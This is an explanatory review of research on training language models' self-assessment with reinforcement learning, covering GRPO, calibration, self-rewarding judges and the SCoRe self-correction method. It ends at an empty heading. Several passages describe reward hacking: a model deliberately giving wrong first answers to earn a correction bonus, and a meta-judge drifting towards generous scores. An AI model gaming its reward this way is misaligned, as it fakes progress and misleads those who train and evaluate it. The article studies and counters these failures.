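# Rewards and self-play for training language models to reason about their own reasoning

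## What self-assessment means here and how reinforcement learning trains it

Most work on training language models concerns the answers they give. Since 2022, a smaller body of research has used reinforcement learning to train self-assessment as well, meaning any output in which a model judges its own answer, ability or conduct. Examples include a stated confidence, a grade, a list of faults and a report on how the model did the task. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, some procedure scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

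Suppose someone asks a model how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. The model adds the 33 multiples of 3 to the 20 multiples of 5, answers 53 and states that it is 90% sure. The right answer is 47, because the sum counts the six multiples of both (15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90) twice. An answer key shows that 53 is wrong, but it is less obvious what to do about the 90%. One miss doesn't show that the figure was bad, since even a model that is right nine times in ten will sometimes be wrong. And if the model grades its own answer, it may repeat the mistake that produced it.

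The source of the score therefore matters a great deal. An external check is a way of judging correctness that the model in training cannot influence, such as an answer key or a test that code must pass. Only some of the methods researchers have tried since 2022 have one.

### Monitoring and control

Psychologists call the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking metacognition. John Flavell's 1979 model of it has four interacting parts: what people know about their own thinking, what they feel while thinking (for example, that a text is too hard), their goals and their strategies. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, translate this model into algorithms for language models. Most later work borrows a simpler account from Nelson and Narens (1990), whose *Metamemory* splits thinking into an object level, which does the work, and a meta-level, which holds a model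 of that work. Monitoring passes information up to the meta-level, and control passes information back down to start, continue or stop what the object level is doing.

In the counting problem, monitoring would mean noticing that 15 is in both lists, or at least stating a lower confidence. Control would mean going back to subtract the overlap, which a system that monitors its work may still fail to do.

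People are not especially good at self-assessment either. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which college students studied each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, then recalled 49% of the items on the test. Influenced by findings like this, the two psychologists treated people's reports about themselves as data to explain, much as a specialist in optics examines a telescope to learn what it distorts. The same approach suits language models, and it requires no position on whether a model is conscious. In this literature, "metacognition" describes behaviour, and the term is used loosely. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), found no agreed definition and many papers that use the word for little more than a model revising its output.

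### Rollouts, rewards and the advantage

A rollout is one complete attempt by a model at a prompt, including the reasoning it writes before its final answer. The simplest way to score a rollout is with a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking the answer against a known solution or a test. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual form, in which the reward is 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

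A score of 1 means little by itself, because on an easy question every attempt earns it. Training needs a baseline. An older algorithm, PPO, gets one by training a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of rollouts for the same question (64 in DeepSeek's experiments) and uses the group's own average as the baseline. The advantage of rollout *i*, with reward r_i, is

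A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Here are four rollouts on the counting problem, with invented confidences.

| Rollout | Final answer | Stated confidence | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 70% | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 53 | 90% | 0 | −1 |
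| 3 | 53 | 90% | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 47 | 70% | 1 | +1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The update reinforces rollouts 1 and 4 and discourages the other two. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every reward would equal the mean, every advantage would be zero, and the group would provide no training signal about the task. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes a training setup that leaves out such groups, collecting only samples with a nonzero advantage until it has enough for an update. Questions that the model always solves or always fails therefore waste computation, so researchers have a reason to care which questions a model trains on.

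This reward does not depend on the stated confidence. But when GRPO scores only the final outcome, it assigns the same advantage to every token (word or piece of a word) in a rollout, including the tokens of "90%". In this group, the update happens to make the overconfident figure less likely. If all four rollouts had stated 90%, the changes to that figure's probability would roughly have cancelled, and the model would have learned to count better without learning to judge when its count might be wrong.

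Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to lopsided groups, which come from very easy or very hard questions. In an evenly split group, the division doubles the raw difference from the mean, from 0.5 to 1. In a group of eight with a single success, it roughly triples the success's difference, from 0.875 to about 2.65. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) dropped the division for this reason in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* and got better results.

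GRPO also limits how much an update can gain by changing the probability of any one token, and it adds a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. The penalty comes from earlier work in which a trained model produced the reward, and too much optimization against such a reward exploits its errors. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. DeepSeek's rewards also came from a trained model, and in one variant the team kept retraining it because an old reward model may no longer be adequate for judging the improved language model. Checking answers against an answer key is harder to exploit, but it still rewards correct answers reached through faulty reasoning.

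### Confidence that matches accuracy, and confidence that matches the model

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. The standard measure is expected calibration error, which *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) writes as

ECE = E[ |E[Y | p] − p| ]

where p is the confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In practice researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% and gets six right, then gives ten more at 60% and again gets six right. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the error is 0.15.

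A model that gets 60% of its answers right and gives 60% confidence for every one has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination. One common statistic, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC partly reflects how good the model is at the task. Psychologists correct for this with the M-ratio, which compares the information in the confidence with the information available from task performance. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison in which AUROC and the M-ratio ranked the same models in exactly opposite orders. The confidence scale also affects the results. When researchers asked models for a confidence from 0 to 100, more than three quarters of the responses fell on three values, and a scale from 0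 to 20 worked better.

Expected calibration error is computed over a whole set of answers, but reinforcement learning requires a score for each rollout. Proper scoring rules, first used in this kind of training in 2025, provide a score for each rollout.

A model's stated confidence can also match its internal uncertainty, which researchers usually estimate by asking the same question many times and measuring how often the answers agree. If the model gives the same wrong answer, 53, in nine out of ten attempts and states 90% confidence, that confidence matches its internal uncertainty but is far too high given its accuracy. If its answers vary widely and it still states 90%, its confidence doesn't match its internal uncertainty either.

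*MetaFaith* (2025) scores this as 1 minus the average gap between how decisively the text states each assertion and how confident the model internally is in it. Its example is the sentence "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which makes one flat assertion and one hedged one. If the wording conveys confidences of 1.0 and 0.5, and resampling gives internal confidences of 1.0 and 0.6, the average gap is 0.05 and the score is 0.95.

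Faithfulness is useful because it makes a hedge such as "possibly" informative to the user. As a training target, though, it has a weakness, because it is measured against the model's own behaviour, which training changes. A model that gave the same wrong answer every time with complete certainty would score a perfect 1. Liu and colleagues, who train for faithfulness, add separate rewards for correct answers and for ordinary calibration, so their method still uses an answer key.

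Different ways of measuring internal uncertainty can also give different results. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses three estimators. DeepSeek-R1-8B is more faithful than the larger QwQ-32B under two of them, but slightly less faithful under the third, which is based on agreement between samples. Faithfulness also stayed stable while accuracy varied, which is some evidence that the two kinds of calibration are separate.

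### Self-play, and why checking might be easier

Self-play is training in which copies of one model, or one model in different roles, act as opponents or provide tasks or feedback for each other. The idea comes from game-playing programs. Arthur Samuel's checkers program improved in the 1950s by playing against a copy of itself, and DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without studying human games. In both cases, the rules of the game determined the winner, regardless of how the program had evaluated the position. A language model that sets itself problems, as several systems have done since May 2025, has no such rules for judging its answers unless someone provides them.

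The usual hope is that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Solving a large sudoku can take a long search, while checking a filled grid takes one pass over the rows, columns and boxes. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) applies the same reasoning to text, since finding a model's most likely response to a prompt is intractable in the worst case, while computing the likelihood of a given response is easy. If models do judge answers better than they generate them, training on their judgements might improve their answers.

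*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made this measurable. They sampled 128 responses to each prompt, had the same model grade each one, and kept those with good grades. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the kept responses minus the accuracy of all the responses. On 4-by-4 sudoku, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model was right 8.8% of the time, and filtering added 17 percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing, so checking solutions was still too hard for the small model, even though it is easy in theory. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point at every model size.

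In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models could recognize a fact before they could produce it. This seems to contradict the trivia result, but the two findings are probably compatible because the models were judging different kinds of answers. Davidson and colleagues mostly gave the models candidate answers, true and false. Song and colleagues had models grade their own samples, which will rarely include the right answer if the model cannot yet produce the fact. Song and colleagues' setup is the relevant one for training on a model's own attempts. Recognition is also flawed, because when Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a newer version, models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one.

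In Song and colleagues' experiments on school mathematics, any gap fell to nearly zero after two or three rounds of training the models on answers they had approved themselves. The chance that at least one of many sampled answers was correct also fell, possibly because the models failed to recognize rare correct answers and settled on common wrong ones. Every model most often graded its own answers 10 out of 10.

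### Where self-assessment enters training

Training can use a self-assessment in several ways, and the table of four rollouts shows how much they differ. One way is to grade the self-assessment with an external check. The answer key shows that 53 is wrong, so a reward that accounts for stated confidence penalizes the model for stating 90% confidence in it. The model can raise its score by answering better or by reporting its confidence more accurately, but it cannot change the answer key.

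Alternatively, the self-assessment can be the reward. Researchers have used both a model's confidence and its verdict as a judge this way, since neither requires labelled answers. This works only as long as higher confidence goes with correct answers, and nothing in the reward maintains that relationship. If the four confidences replace the rewards in the GRPO formula, the advantages change sign, so the two wrong rollouts get +1 and the two right ones get −1.

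Researchers can also use a model's self-assessment to choose its training tasks. Liu and colleagues asked a model to rate, from 0 to 100, how well its wording on each question matched its internal confidence, then trained it on equal numbers of the highest-rated and lowest-rated questions. This worked better than choosing only the questions it handled badly. If something else scores the attempts, a poor self-rating mainly makes training less efficient. Liu and colleagues also used self-assessment to adjust the size of the update. When a rollout was more faithful than its group's average, they multiplied the faithfulness part of its advantage by a factor between 1 and 2, depending on how accurately the model had predicted its own faithfulness.

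The remaining option is to have the model answer, then write a report on what it did, and to reward the report for honesty without changing the answer's score. If admitting a shortcut lowered the answer's score, the model would have an incentive to leave the shortcut out of the report. A person or program still has to judge whether the report is honest.

None of these arrangements guarantees that the words describe what the model computed. Written reasoning often contains phrases like "wait, let me check that", and GRPO reinforces them if they tend to appear in rollouts that end correctly, whether or not the model checked anything. Liu and colleagues survey evidence that gives reason for doubt. In some reasoning models, reflective passages often barely changed the model's confidence. DeepSeek-R1 could not track the length of its own reasoning, although smaller models trained on its outputs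 had a reliable internal estimate of how far along they were. In other experiments, researchers planted a concept in a model's internal activations and asked whether it noticed anything. The model sometimes detected the concept, but the ability was fragile.

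## 2022 to 2024: models learn to judge and correct their own answers

### Asking a model whether its answer is true

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether language models can tell which of their own answers are right. They wanted models to be honest, and a model has to recognize what it doesn't know before it can say so. The models had up to 52 billion parameters, and nearly all of them had been trained only to predict text, without reinforcement learning.

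In the basic test, a model answered a question about trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, code or the missing last word of a story. The researchers then showed it the question and its answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and read off the probability it gave to (A). They called this P(True). With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to sit near 50% and calibration was poor. With twenty examples it became reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on short answers. (In the counting problem, a model that sees 47, 53, 47, 47 and 50 has some reason to doubt the 53.)

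Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that checking was improving faster than answering, and expected that models could use checking to supervise themselves or one another. A less encouraging side result was that models were worse at telling right from wrong among their own answers than among a smaller model's.

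The team also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. A model produced 30 answers to each trivia question, and the researchers graded them against the answer key. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the best prediction was the model's actual success rate of two thirds. The researchers used ordinary supervised training on these labels for both the model and an extra output, called P(IK), which gives the prediction. The table shows the AUROC of the largest model's predictions, where 0.5 is chance.

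| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The skill carried over unevenly to new tasks, and calibration carried over less well. On story completion, the model trained on trivia gave low probabilities to almost everything. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by predicting 50% every time.

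A model could predict whether it knows an answer just by learning which questions are generally hard. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues took two models of equal size trained on different text and looked at the questions only one of them got right. They compared each model's average P(IK), its predicted probability that it knows the answer. The first model averaged 46% on questions only it could answer and 41% on questions only the other could. The second averaged 48% and 41%, respectively. The predictions reflected some self-knowledge, but the average gap was only about six percentage points.

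### Correction without an answer key

By 2023 many researchers believed that models could correct their reasoning as well as judge it. Several papers had reported large gains from asking a model to review its answer, write feedback and try again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of the best-known gains depended on the answer key, because the experimenters had checked each attempt against it and stopped when the answer was right. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the key, with at most two rounds of revision. The figures are percentages of right answers.

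| Model and test | First answer | Revised, key decides when to stop | Revised twice, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

When the answer key is used so that the model retries only its wrong answers, accuracy cannot fall. A rough calculation shows that raising it takes little skill. The common-sense questions have five options. If GPT-3.5 had picked at random among the options it had not yet tried each time it was told it was wrong, it would have fixed a quarter of its errors in the first round and a third of the rest in the second, and finished at about 88%. The real procedure, which included written feedback, reached 89.7%.

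Without the answer key, the model has to decide which answers to leave alone. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the mathematics problems, and when it did switch, it was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than to correct a wrong one. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning". The decision gets harder as models improve, because there are fewer errors to fix and more right answers to lose. At GPT-4's accuracy of 95.5%, a reviewer that overturned one right answer in twenty would lose more right answers than it could gain by fixing every error.

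The wording of the prompts explains part of the drop in scores. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answer, which suggests that there are some. When they asked the newer GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, its score fell by only half a point on each test after two rounds. Still, none of the prompts they tried improved the scores. On school mathematics, a debate between copies of a model did better than a single answer, reaching 83.0% with nine responses, but a majority vote over nine responses reached 88.2%. In another earlier result, the first prompt did not say that the text had to include every word on a list, and the correction prompt added that instruction. When Huang and colleagues put the instruction in the first prompt, correction made the texts worse.

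This result does not necessarily contradict Kadavath and colleagues, who had found self-evaluation promising a year earlier. They measured only monitoring, by checking whether right answers got higher probabilities on average, while Huang and colleagues measured monitoring and control together. A signal can be good enough to rank answers but too weak to justify changing them. The two papers also used different models and prompts, which makes a closer comparison difficult.

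### Self-rewarding: generate, judge, pair, retrain

Researchers next used the model's own judgement to train it. At the time, people usually compared pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learned their preferences and stayed fixed while the language model improved. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), at Meta and New York University, saw the fixed reward model as a bottleneck. They argued that superhuman systems would need superhuman feedback, and proposed a model whose judging would improve along with its answers.

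They started from Llama 2, Meta's open model, in its 70-billion-parameter version. It first learned from 3,200 instructions with responses that people had written, and from 1,630 examples of grading. To make the grading examples, a model scored responses that people had already ranked, and the researchers kept the scores that agreed with the human ranking. Then the loop began:

1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts, and the model in training wrote four responses to each.
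2. The same model graded each response three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. The rubric added one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, up to five.
3. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt became a preference pair. If the scores were equal, the researchers threw the pair away.
4. The model trained on the pairs, and the improved model went back to the start.

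For the last step they used direct preference optimization, or DPO, which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, it minimizes

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − log(π(l) / π_ref(l)) ] )

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference copy, σ is the logistic function, and β (set to 0.1) controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference copy. The loss falls as w gains probability relative to l. The first pass through the loop produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

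On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9% before the loop to 15.4% after the first pass and 20.4% after the second. The model's agreement with human rankings of response pairs also rose, from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. Yuan and colleagues described this as "a kind of virtuous circle", though they expected it to level off. But most of the improvement in judging came before the loop. Agreement was 65.1% without the grading examples, so data anchored to human rankings added more than 13 points, while two rounds of self-training added three.

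The average response also grew, from 1,092 characters to 2,552. Automatic judges tend to favour long responses, so some of the rise in win rate may reflect length, although the researchers' own blind comparisons on 50 prompts showed the same trend as GPT-4's verdicts. The model improved little in mathematics, and its accuracy on a standard set of school problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two passes. Yuan and colleagues attributed the weak results on reasoning to their seed prompts, which contained few reasoning tasks. A year later, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) still described existing self-rewarding methods as performing poorly in mathematics. From May 2025, researchers tested much more directly what happens when a model's own verdict is its reward.

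After the first stage, nothing outside the model checked the training signal, though the team used another company's model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop each round. Yuan and colleagues did not settle whether their method could lead to reward hacking.

### A judge for the judge

In the self-rewarding loop, the model got slightly better at judging only as a by-product of getting better at following instructions. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), also from Meta and collaborators in Berkeley and New York, added training in judging by giving one model a third role. As actor it writes responses, as judge it scores them, and as meta-judge it compares two of its own judgements of the same response and picks the more accurate one.

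Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven responses to each prompt and judged each one eleven times. To train the judge, the researchers chose the response whose eleven scores varied most, where the judge was least certain. The meta-judge compared the judgements two at a time, in both orders, because it tended to favour whichever judgement appeared in a particular position. The researchers used the wins and losses to calculate Elo ratings, as for chess players, and made the best and worst judgements into a preference pair for DPO. They dropped pairs in which the winning judgement was too long.

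The researchers controlled response length by changing how they chose the actor's pairs. The winner became the shortest response with a score close to the top, rather than the top-scoring response, and the loser became the longest with a score close to the bottom. A parameter ρ sets how close. If the scores for a prompt run from 3 to 5 and ρ is 0.4, the winner is the shortest response scoring at least 4.2, and the loser is the longest scoring at most 3.8. With this rule, the average response grew only from 1,899 to 2,003 characters over four rounds. Without it in the fourth round, the average was 2,212.

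The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on a version of AlpacaEval 2 that corrects for length. Self-rewarding with the same length rule but no meta-judge reached 35.5%, so the meta-judge accounts for about four of the 16.5 points gained. The evidence that the meta-judge produced a better judge is weak. On 170 pairs of responses where GPT-4 had a consistent preference, agreement with GPT-4 rose from 56.0% for the original model to 57.4% after four rounds, a difference of two or three pairs. On pairs that the judge had picked out itself, the trained judge was well ahead of the untrained one after two rounds but level with it after four.

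The meta-judge also developed a bias of its own. When two judgements gave different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. A judge trained on those preferences learns to be generous, and its average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good responses from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. Adding a level of judgement had not added an external check, since the meta-judge was the same model with the same tastes. (The idea of judging the judge returned in proof checking, from November 2025.)

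### SCoRe: two attempts and an answer key

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) revisits the problem Huang and colleagues posed. In SCoRe, the paper's method from Google DeepMind, the model solves a problem, reads an instruction saying that its solution might contain an error, and solves the problem again. The instruction is the same whether or not there is an error, and SCoRe uses an answer key only during training, so the model has to learn when to leave an answer alone.

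Before it was trained to correct itself, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of the problems in MATH, a test of competition mathematics, on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second. Kumar and colleagues first tried supervised training on examples of successful corrections. In the best version, second attempts scored 1.8 points higher than first attempts. The models mostly learned to keep their first answers, and what they learned about fixing errors applied to the original model's mistakes, which differed from their own.

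Reinforcement learning avoids the second problem because the model practises on its own current mistakes. But when the team rewarded only a correct second answer, both attempts improved and the gap between them didn't grow. In training, a model can earn that reward equally well by correcting errors or by getting the first answer right and repeating it, and the model learned to repeat. SCoRe therefore has two stages.

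Stage I rewards only the second attempt and holds the first in place. With r₂ equal to 1 if the second answer is right and 0 otherwise, training maximizes the average of

r₂ − β₂ · KL(first attempts now ‖ first attempts of the base model)

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, so this term penalizes drift as GRPO's does, but only on the first attempt. The model can't raise its reward much by improving its first answer, so it has to get better at revising.

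Stage II rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. It maximizes the average of

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

minus a much lighter KL penalty on both attempts. The multiplier α was 10, so turning a wrong answer into a right one earned a large bonus, and the reverse carried an equally large penalty.

### Why a bonus for improvement can reward a bad start

A model that knows the answer could collect the bonus by getting the first attempt wrong on purpose. The table shows the reward for each outcome.

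| First → second answer | First attempt's reward | Second attempt's reward, with bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong → right | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |

If training credited the total reward to both attempts, the model would earn 2 for giving the right answer twice and 11 for faking an error and then "correcting" it. At the rates with which the finished SCoRe model kept or broke correct answers and fixed wrong ones on MATH, honest attempts would average about 1.7 per problem. If the model instead always wrote a wrong answer first and then solved the problem properly, with its usual 60% success rate, it would average 6.6.

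Stage I initially makes spoiling the first attempt a bad strategy. If the base model gets a question right 90% of the time, getting it wrong every time would mean a KL divergence of at least 2.3, which subtracts 0.23 from the training objective at the β₂ of 0.1 that the team used for mathematics. The model would gain nothing in return, because Stage I gives the same reward for a correct second answer whatever the first answer was. The model therefore enters Stage II with normal first attempts and some practice at revising them. Kumar and colleagues designed Stage I to stop the model from settling into not correcting at all, so the protection against spoiled first attempts is better seen as a side effect.

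That protection would not be enough in Stage II, where the weight of the penalty drops to 0.01. The same trick would then incur a penalty of about 0.02, against a gain of 9. SCoRe removes the incentive there by updating each attempt using only that attempt's own reward. The first attempt earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and it gets none of the bonus. If a fraction γ of the second attempt's reward were added to the first's, a deliberately wrong first attempt would earn γ(1 + α) and a right one 1 + γ, so the trick would increase the reward whenever γα exceeded 1. Kumar and colleagues tried γ = 0.8, but with α = 1, which keeps γα below 1, and the model went back to not correcting its answers.

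Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) encountered the exploit in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*. They trained a model that handles images and text to write both answers in a single response, and gave the whole response a reward of 1 for wrong then right and 0.75 for right twice. The 0.25 bonus was enough that, after about 200 training steps, the model was reasoning correctly, deliberately stating a wrong first answer and then making a trivial correction. Its overall reasoning also got worse. Ding and colleagues fixed this with an approach similar to Stage I. They stopped updating the model on its first answers and added a KL penalty to keep those answers close to the original model's.

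Another way to discourage a model from faking errors is to set the rewards so that it gains nothing by doing so. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) have a model answer, argue against its answer, judge the argument and answer again. A right first answer earns a full point. Recovering from a wrong one earns at most one extra point, so deliberately starting with a wrong answer can earn as much as starting with a right one, but never more.

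### What SCoRe gained

Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on mathematics and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. All figures are percentages of the problems.

| Test and model | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Right → wrong | Wrong → right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, base | 52.6 | 41.4 | 15.8 | 4.6 |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
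| HumanEval, base | 53.7 | 56.7 | 4.9 | 7.9 |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 3.0 | 15.2 |

Before training, a second attempt at MATH problems lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points. After training, it raised accuracy by 4.4 points, which Kumar and colleagues called the first significantly positive result for self-correction without outside feedback. Of the 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. In code, by contrast, most of the improvement came from correcting wrong answers. Training does not appear to have harmed first attempts, which improved in mathematics and dropped in code by only two problems out of 164.

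SCoRe's gain between attempts on MATH fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without Stage I, and to 2.6 without the bonus. Correction with SCoRe also beat majority voting alone when both used the same number of solutions, a comparison that Huang and colleagues had asked for. With 32 solutions per problem, voting over independent attempts added 7.4 points, while using half of the 32 for corrections and then voting added 10.5.

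The method did not transfer easily to small models. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that the KL penalty on first attempts made their training collapse and the reward fall to zero, perhaps because these models had so little ability to correct themselves before training.

SCoRe may also teach a narrower skill than knowing when one is wrong. Abbasloo and Cheng had other models argue against a model's answers and measured how often it abandoned correct ones. Before SCoRe training, Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, abandoned between 17% and 61% of its correct answers, depending on the challenger. Training made its first answers more accurate, but it still abandoned correct answers under challenge at close to the old rate.

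## Early 2025: whether self-checking emerges from rewarding correct answers

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

SCoRe needed two training stages and a bonus for improvement before a model's second thoughts did more good than harm. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that self-checking had appeared under a much simpler reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model (one trained only to continue text). Developers usually have a base model imitate worked examples before reinforcement learning begins. DeepSeek skipped that step, on the hypothesis that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model tried. It used GRPO on problems in mathematics, code and logic, with

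reward = accuracy reward + format reward

at equal weight. For the accuracy reward, a program compared the final answer with the known one or ran the code on tests. For the format reward, the model had to put its reasoning between a pair of tags. Neither part depended on length, checking or any particular way of reasoning. DeepSeek also avoided trained reward models, having found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training.

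Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with majority voting. Responses grew longer throughout. Length and accuracy both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens. The researchers also saw more reflection and more exploration of alternative solutions, and use of the word "wait" rose suddenly at one point.

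In the best-known passage, the model is solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares both sides twice, reaches a fourth-degree equation, and writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then starts again with the same first step. The published excerpt ends before the answer, so it doesn't show whether reconsidering helped.

### Why correct answers might be enough

There is a good argument that self-checking needs no reward of its own. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at the counting problem. Four include a check for double-counting, and three of those are right. Of the other twelve, six are right. Under the GRPO formula, the attempts with a check have an average advantage of +0.38 and the rest average −0.13, so the update makes checking more likely without anyone having to define or detect a check. If checking never improved the answer, the update would not make it more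 likely on average.

Rewarding checking directly requires defining what counts as checking, and a model can learn to meet that definition without checking anything. Ding and colleagues' model did this by deliberately stating wrong answers so it could "correct" them. When only the final answer is rewarded, a staged correction uses extra tokens without increasing the reward.

But GRPO also reinforces phrases like "let me check" that merely accompany success, and it can't reinforce a behaviour that never occurs. If the base model already checked its work now and then, reinforcement learning amplified the habit and did not create it. And because the reward ignores stated confidence, it covers only the kind of self-assessment that changes the answer. (Researchers began measuring what this does to calibration in July 2025.)

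### Reflection in base models

DeepSeek had released the base model, so it was easy to test whether it already checked its own work. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 questions from the MATH collection to DeepSeek-V3-Base and five smaller base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. They counted a response as self-reflective only if it contained a phrase from a short list, such as "recheck" or "think again", and GPT-4o-mini also classified it as self-reflective. They left "wait" off the list because it produced too many false positives.

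Nearly all the base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, reflected on some questions. One of DeepSeek-V3-Base's answers contains the line "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, reflected more often, so training had strengthened the behaviour.

To test whether reflection was associated with accuracy, Liu and colleagues took the questions on which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts. They sampled 100 responses to each and compared those that reflected with those that didn't. On nearly half the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate than the others. Comparing responses to the same question controls for difficulty, but if the model reflects mostly on attempts that have already gone wrong, reflective responses could be less accurate even when reflection helps. Liu and colleagues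 also leave open the possibility that reflection helps the model explore during training.

The paper also found that GRPO itself can lengthen responses, a change many people had read as a sign of deeper thought. The usual GRPO objective divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 therefore contributes −0.002 per token if it is 500 tokens long, but only −0.0002 if it is 5,000 tokens long. Because long wrong answers receive a smaller penalty per token, the model drifts towards them. Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, and trained a small Qwen model both ways. With ordinary GRPO, responses kept lengthening after the reward's rise had slowed. The corrected version prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter, while accuracy held up. Some of the growth in published training runs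 may therefore be an artefact of the formula. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's wrong answers were much longer than its right ones (about 8,200 characters against 5,000), though harder questions could also explain that.

Later work mostly agrees that reflection originates before reinforcement learning. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) reaches this conclusion by tracking the word "wait", a marker of reflection, through the stages of a base model's training and through reinforcement learning on base models with and without it. The paper also cites a contrary report that self-verification emerged when another team trained a trillion-parameter model without worked examples. That team did not report how often the base model already produced the marker, so it is unclear whether the behaviour was new or amplified.

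### What a model needs before training starts

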